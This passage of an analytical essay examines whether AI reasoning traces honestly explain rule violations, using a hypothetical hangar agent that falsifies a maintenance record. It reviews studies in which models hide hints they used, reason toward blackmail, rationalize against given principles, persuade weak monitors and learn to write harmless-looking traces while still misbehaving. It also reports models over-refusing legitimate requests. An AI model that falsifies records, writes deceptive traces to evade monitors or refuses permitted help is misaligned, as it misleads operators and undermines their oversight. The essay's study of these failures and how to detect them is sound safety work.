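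Models also readily produce moral language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and collected more than 600 responses. Judge models then placed each response on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the responses, while the researchers estimate that they account for only about 20 percent of human reasoning. About half of human reasoning falls in the fourth stage, which centers on rules and social order, compared with 10 percent of the models' responses.

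Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think training rewards models for sounding principled, so models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17 on the six-point scale. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave principled reasons for choices the researchers associated with lower stages.

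There are several replies, some of which Kasat and colleagues make. Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what developers reward in training, so models could score high whether or not they reason well. Tests of behavior cannot show what happens inside a model. For most of the models, reasons and choices did go together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The mismatch in the remaining models is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe a person's reasons, not their choices. Someone at any stage can decide that the man should steal the drug or that he should not. Assigning a stage to the choice itself, as the researchers had to do, is therefore questionable.

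The study is still a good reason not to read much into the hangar agent's sentence. If models justify nearly everything in elevated terms, the agent's elevated justification for the false record does little to distinguish it from one that would have acted properly.

### Whether the reasoning helped produce the violation

Researchers can start an AI agent many times from the same point, alter its reasoning, and count the false records. Nobody can rerun the technician's evening to see whether he would have signed if he hadn't thought of the patient.

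#### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that a trace must meet to count as a faithful explanation. The first is causal relevance. If someone could replace the sentence about the patient with its opposite and the agent would still make the false record, the sentence is causally irrelevant. The second is causal dependence, which requires the decision to rest on the written reasoning and not on something else, such as a reward for punctual departures. The third is completeness, which requires the trace to include all the important causes, though not every internal step. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by the usual standards of logic or law.

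Soundness is the least useful condition here, because a bad argument can cause a violation as easily as a good one. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not strictly required, since a model may reason badly, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary.

Their main evidence that traces fail these conditions comes from experiments with planted hints. In one, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In the hangar example, the equivalent would be an agent whose instructions stress punctuality but whose trace mentions only the patient.

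The rates depend on the test. In a different experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59 percent of the time. They also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on reasoning traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 papers about such traces and found that 21.7 percent based a method or a safety argument on them. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

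Defenders of reasoning traces reply, with good reason, that a trace can be useful without being a complete explanation. If the hangar agent writes that it will skip the analysis, the operator learns that the record is false, whatever caused the agent to make it. Defenders also argue that on hard tasks a model has to work out the answer in text, so the text is part of what produces the answer. This argument probably helps little with the patient sentence, since recording "complete" requires no working out, but it would apply to an agent that had to invent plausible pressure readings to go with the record.

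One could object that the standard is too strict because people also misreport their reasons. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check people's accounts in critical work against documents, that training can teach models to give reasons that don't reflect what drives their behavior, and that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internals in ways they aren't allowed to inspect a person's. Their standard is right for someone who claims to know why an agent made false records, but it seems too strict for someone who only wants to catch them.

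#### Running the task again without the reason

*Thought Branches* (2025) applies the most direct test. Models in a fictional scenario could blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, and their reasoning traces often included sentences about their own survival. The researchers removed such a sentence, let the model rewrite the rest of the trace, and repeated this if the idea came back. Sentences about survival took the fewest attempts to get rid of, about one to four.

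Removing the sentences about survival hardly changed whether the model chose blackmail. The effect, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.001 and 0.003, where zero means no change. For a model that chooses blackmail in half its runs, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing Kyle, had more influence. The researchers conclude that the sentences about survival work more like justifications after the fact.

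To apply the test to the hangar agent, suppose it makes the false record in 40 of 100 runs, and researchers then remove every mention of the patient from its reasoning. If it still makes the false record in 38 of 100 runs, those mentions had almost no effect. If the number drops to 5, they probably caused most of the false records. Removing the patient from the assignment is a separate test, because the fact that someone is waiting for surgery could influence the agent even if mentioning it in the reasoning does not.

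Removing one reason may have little effect even if an agent's reasons do influence what it does. A technician with five excuses would probably still sign if he lost one. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in language models, which can often reach the same answer by several routes, so blocking one changes little. Researchers would therefore have to remove the agent's justifications together as well as one at a time. They would also have to keep the altered trace natural, since a model may behave oddly after text it would never have written.

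#### Reasons before and after a choice

An operator who finds the false record might ask the agent why it created that record. The agent's answer is new text, written under different conditions from the trace.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. In some runs the models reasoned before choosing, and in others they chose first and then explained the choice. Another model sorted the reasons into those about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and those about duties, such as treating everyone equally. Reasons about outcomes made up about 53 percent of those given before a choice and about 62 percent of those given after one.

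The abstract describes the earlier reasoning as favoring duties, but on these averages it was close to evenly divided, and the balance shifted in the later explanations. The choices also differed. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Reasoning first therefore seems to influence decisions, though these scores don't show which reasons had the influence. Reasons given before a choice also predicted it better than later explanations did.

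Samway and colleagues say that they cannot establish causes. They also compared separate runs, so they did not compare a model's explanation with the trace that led to the same choice. Still, their results suggest that the hangar's investigators should give the trace more weight than the account the agent gave the next morning. That account may emphasize the patient's survival more than the trace does, because models tend to give that kind of reason when explaining themselves.

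#### Training against written principles

A trace may also accurately record biased reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how such reasoning arises by training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. One of the five training setups rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the others rewarded it for preferring a safe option, a risky one, an immediate payoff or a later one.

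Howe and Carroll then gave each model written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and argued more often that their answers complied with them. In an example that fits Bandura's category of moral justification, one model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help the fight against racism.

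The two versions about risk resemble the test of reversing the reason, since the reasons followed from the training in both. A model trained toward caution argued for caution when the principles called for risk, and a model trained toward risk argued for risk when they called for caution.

Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate another model's reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated 50 of the same examples. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and at most one point apart in 46. After they grouped the scores into genuine (1 or 2) and motivated (3 to 5), agreement reached a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from one version of the experiment and one stage of training.

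Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. The table applies their distinction to the hangar agent.

| | The agent considers both options fairly | The agent looks only for reasons to skip the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The trace reflects this reasoning | The trace weighs the patient against the purpose of the record. | The trace lists the patient, the deadline and the clean history, which are all the agent considered. |
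| The trace does not reflect it | The trace gives a tidier argument than the one the agent used. | The trace describes a balanced review that never took place. |

In the upper right cell, the trace includes all of the reasoning and contains no lies. It can still mislead a reader, because the reasoning left out the technicians and crew who rely on the record. Howe and Carroll found that such reasoning could persuade a weak monitor to approve answers it had correctly rejected when it didn't see the reasoning.

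Howe and Carroll tested only one small model and ran each experiment once. All the training examples pushed against the principles the model was later given, a situation they consider unlikely at a leading developer. In four of the five versions, the prompt asked the model which answer it believed was right before it went through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they dropped that step, the models followed the principles more, but the trend usually remained.

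The experiments also do not show that the reasoning caused the violations. Training increased excuses and violations together, and the two also rise together in the questionnaires on moral disengagement. Howe and Carroll believe that the models did not need the reasoning to produce the answers.

#### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for rationalization in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this on three small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, for example that an expert favored answer A. They classified a model's reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer. They kept only the cases in which the trace did not mention the hint.

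They then trained probes, statistical classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize the motivated cases. Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning scored between 65 and 82 percent. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would score 50 percent. When these probes only had to separate switched answers from answers that matched the hint anyway, they did about as well as a small monitor model that had read the whole trace. Probes that read the activations at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, though only slightly for one of the three models.

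In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, a probe could also identify which answer the hint had favored. Its accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and rose to 95 percent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, without ever mentioning it.

If a probe could predict the hangar agent's false record before the trace began, the sentence about the patient could not have created the agent's tendency to falsify the record. But the sentence could still have contributed, just as a justification the technician thinks of after deciding may be what lets him sign. A score of 65 to 82 percent also leaves many cases in which the outcome was still open, or at least the probe could not predict it.

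Following an expert's hint can also be reasonable, and then the fault is leaving the expert out of the explanation. Mirtaheri and Belkin have not shown whether the features their probes rely on cause the motivated answers, and they have not tested probes outside multiple-choice questions. To train a probe for the hangar, the operator would first need many examples in which it knew whether the agent's stated reason was the real one.

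### Whether anything like self-censure fell silent

Bandura's theory would apply to the agent only if it had a standard against false records and a restraint that its stated reason weakened.

The models that Li and colleagues tested condemned most of their own violations afterwards, so they can apply a standard at least when asked to judge. Howe and Carroll's models provide weaker evidence of standards, because their principles came from a prompt and contradicted their training. They may be closer to an employee who was given a rule but never accepted it.

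Evidence about restraint is harder to obtain. Restraint need not involve feelings, since a process could play roughly the role of anticipated guilt by responding to an act as forbidden and making it less likely. Models that learn to refuse harmful requests must have some process that leads to refusal, though it may work quite differently from guilt.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a study of how models respond to requests for help with breaking rules, cites a report by Zhao and colleagues that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether they will refuse it. If this is also true when the harm is a false record, researchers could measure both representations in the hangar agent, with and without the sentence about the patient.

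| Effect of adding the sentence | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent registers the false record as less wrong and is less inclined to refuse. | The reason changed its judgment of the act, rightly or wrongly. |
| It registers the record as equally wrong but is less inclined to refuse. | The standard remains and the restraint has weakened, which is closest to moral disengagement. |
| Neither changes, but it makes the record more often. | The restraint is still there, and the goal of an on-time departure outweighs it. |
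| Nothing changes, including how often it makes the record. | The sentence is decoration. |

None of the studies described here included such a test, so nobody has shown that an AI system silenced anything like self-censure. Even a result in the second row would not show that the weakening caused the false record. To test that, researchers would have to restore the inclination to refuse and see whether the agent stopped.

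The evidence that excuses work by reducing guilt is fairly weak in people too. But there are other reasons to think the technician can feel guilty, including how people behave after doing wrong and what they know from their own lives. The agent learned to write from text by people who made the same excuses, so it could reproduce them whether or not it has anything like guilt to reduce. The same words are therefore weaker evidence of disengagement when an agent writes them than when the technician says them.

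For many practical purposes, the operator can leave this question open. If removing the justification makes the agent stop falsifying records, the operator has learned something useful about preventing falsification. In the meantime, it is accurate to say that the trace contains a moral justification, but the evidence doesn't support calling the agent morally disengaged.

### Sound exceptions and false alarms

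If the agent had let the jet leave, recorded that the analysis had not been run, and told the pilot why, its trace could still contain the same sentence about the patient. A monitor that searches for moral justifications would flag both traces, even though in the second case the agent disclosed the exception to the people entitled to judge it.

The tests that distinguish a rationalization from a sound exception need information from outside the trace, such as whether the hospital can wait. They also assume that some exceptions are sound. A system that treats every reason for breaking a rule as an excuse will catch the rationalizations, but it will misjudge people and agents who have a good case.

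#### Models that refuse to help with bad rules

Pattison and colleagues found language models making a similar mistake. They used a model to generate 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone without the authority to impose it, or allowed a justified exception. In one, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The control requests involved fair rules that deserved obedience.

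Eighteen model versions from seven families declined 75.4 percent of requests for help with bad rules, and 59.6 percent even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. They helped more often with requests about bad rules (24.6 percent) than with requests about fair ones (4.2 percent). In 57.5 percent of their responses about bad rules, including most of their refusals, the models discussed why the rule might not bind the user.

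This is further evidence that a model can argue for an exception in its trace without acting on it. The 57.5 percent figure is probably too high, however, because the judge model gave credit for discussing the reason more often than human reviewers did.

The overall refusal rate may also exaggerate the problem. The researchers studied only requests for help evading rules, so they excluded users who asked for help writing a complaint. They counted a model as declining to help if it answered a request for evasion by suggesting an appeal. Someone who thinks people should normally raise objections with whoever is responsible for the rule might consider that good advice, though it would be little use to the journalist, because the censors are responsible for the rule.

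Making models more willing to help does not solve the problem either. Grok-4 helped with 58 percent of requests about bad rules, the highest rate in the study, but also with 33.5 percent of those about fair ones. If fair and bad rules are equally common, about 37 percent of the requests Grok-4 helps with concern fair rules (33.5 ÷ 91.5). For all the models together, which help much less often, the figure is about 15 percent (4.2 ÷ 28.8).

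#### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if rationalizations are rare. If the hangar's agents write 1,000 rationales for departing from a rule, and 20 are rationalizations, a detector that catches 90 percent of rationalizations will flag 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980 rationales, it will raise 98 false alarms. The operator will then receive 116 flags, of which about 16 percent are correct.

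The same detector would look much better in a laboratory. If researchers designed tasks to provoke violations and 200 of the 1,000 rationales were rationalizations, it would catch 180 and wrongly flag 80, so about 69 percent of its flags would be right. The human rater's agreement with Howe and Carroll's judge was likewise measured on a model trained to go against its principles, where motivated reasoning was common, so it does not show how many flags would be right in ordinary use.

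For half its flags in the hangar to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 1.8 percent of the sound rationales (18 ÷ 980) while still catching 90 percent of the unsound ones. A second monitor that reads the same trace may not help much, because the wording that misled the first could mislead the second too.

The operator would do better to compare the flagged records with the system's log, which shows whether the analysis ran. Checking 116 records instead of 1,000 is a modest amount of work, and it finds any false ones without anyone having to decide whether the agent's reason was an excuse. If comparing every record with the log takes little work, the operator can do that and also catch the two rationalizations that the detector missed, along with false records for which the agent gave no reason.

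The flags would be a poor basis for training. If the operator penalized the agent for every flagged rationale, 98 of the 116 penalties would be for rationales that were not rationalizations. Barez and colleagues also cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models penalized for what a monitor found in their traces learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. The hangar's agent could likewise stop mentioning the patient but still make the false record.
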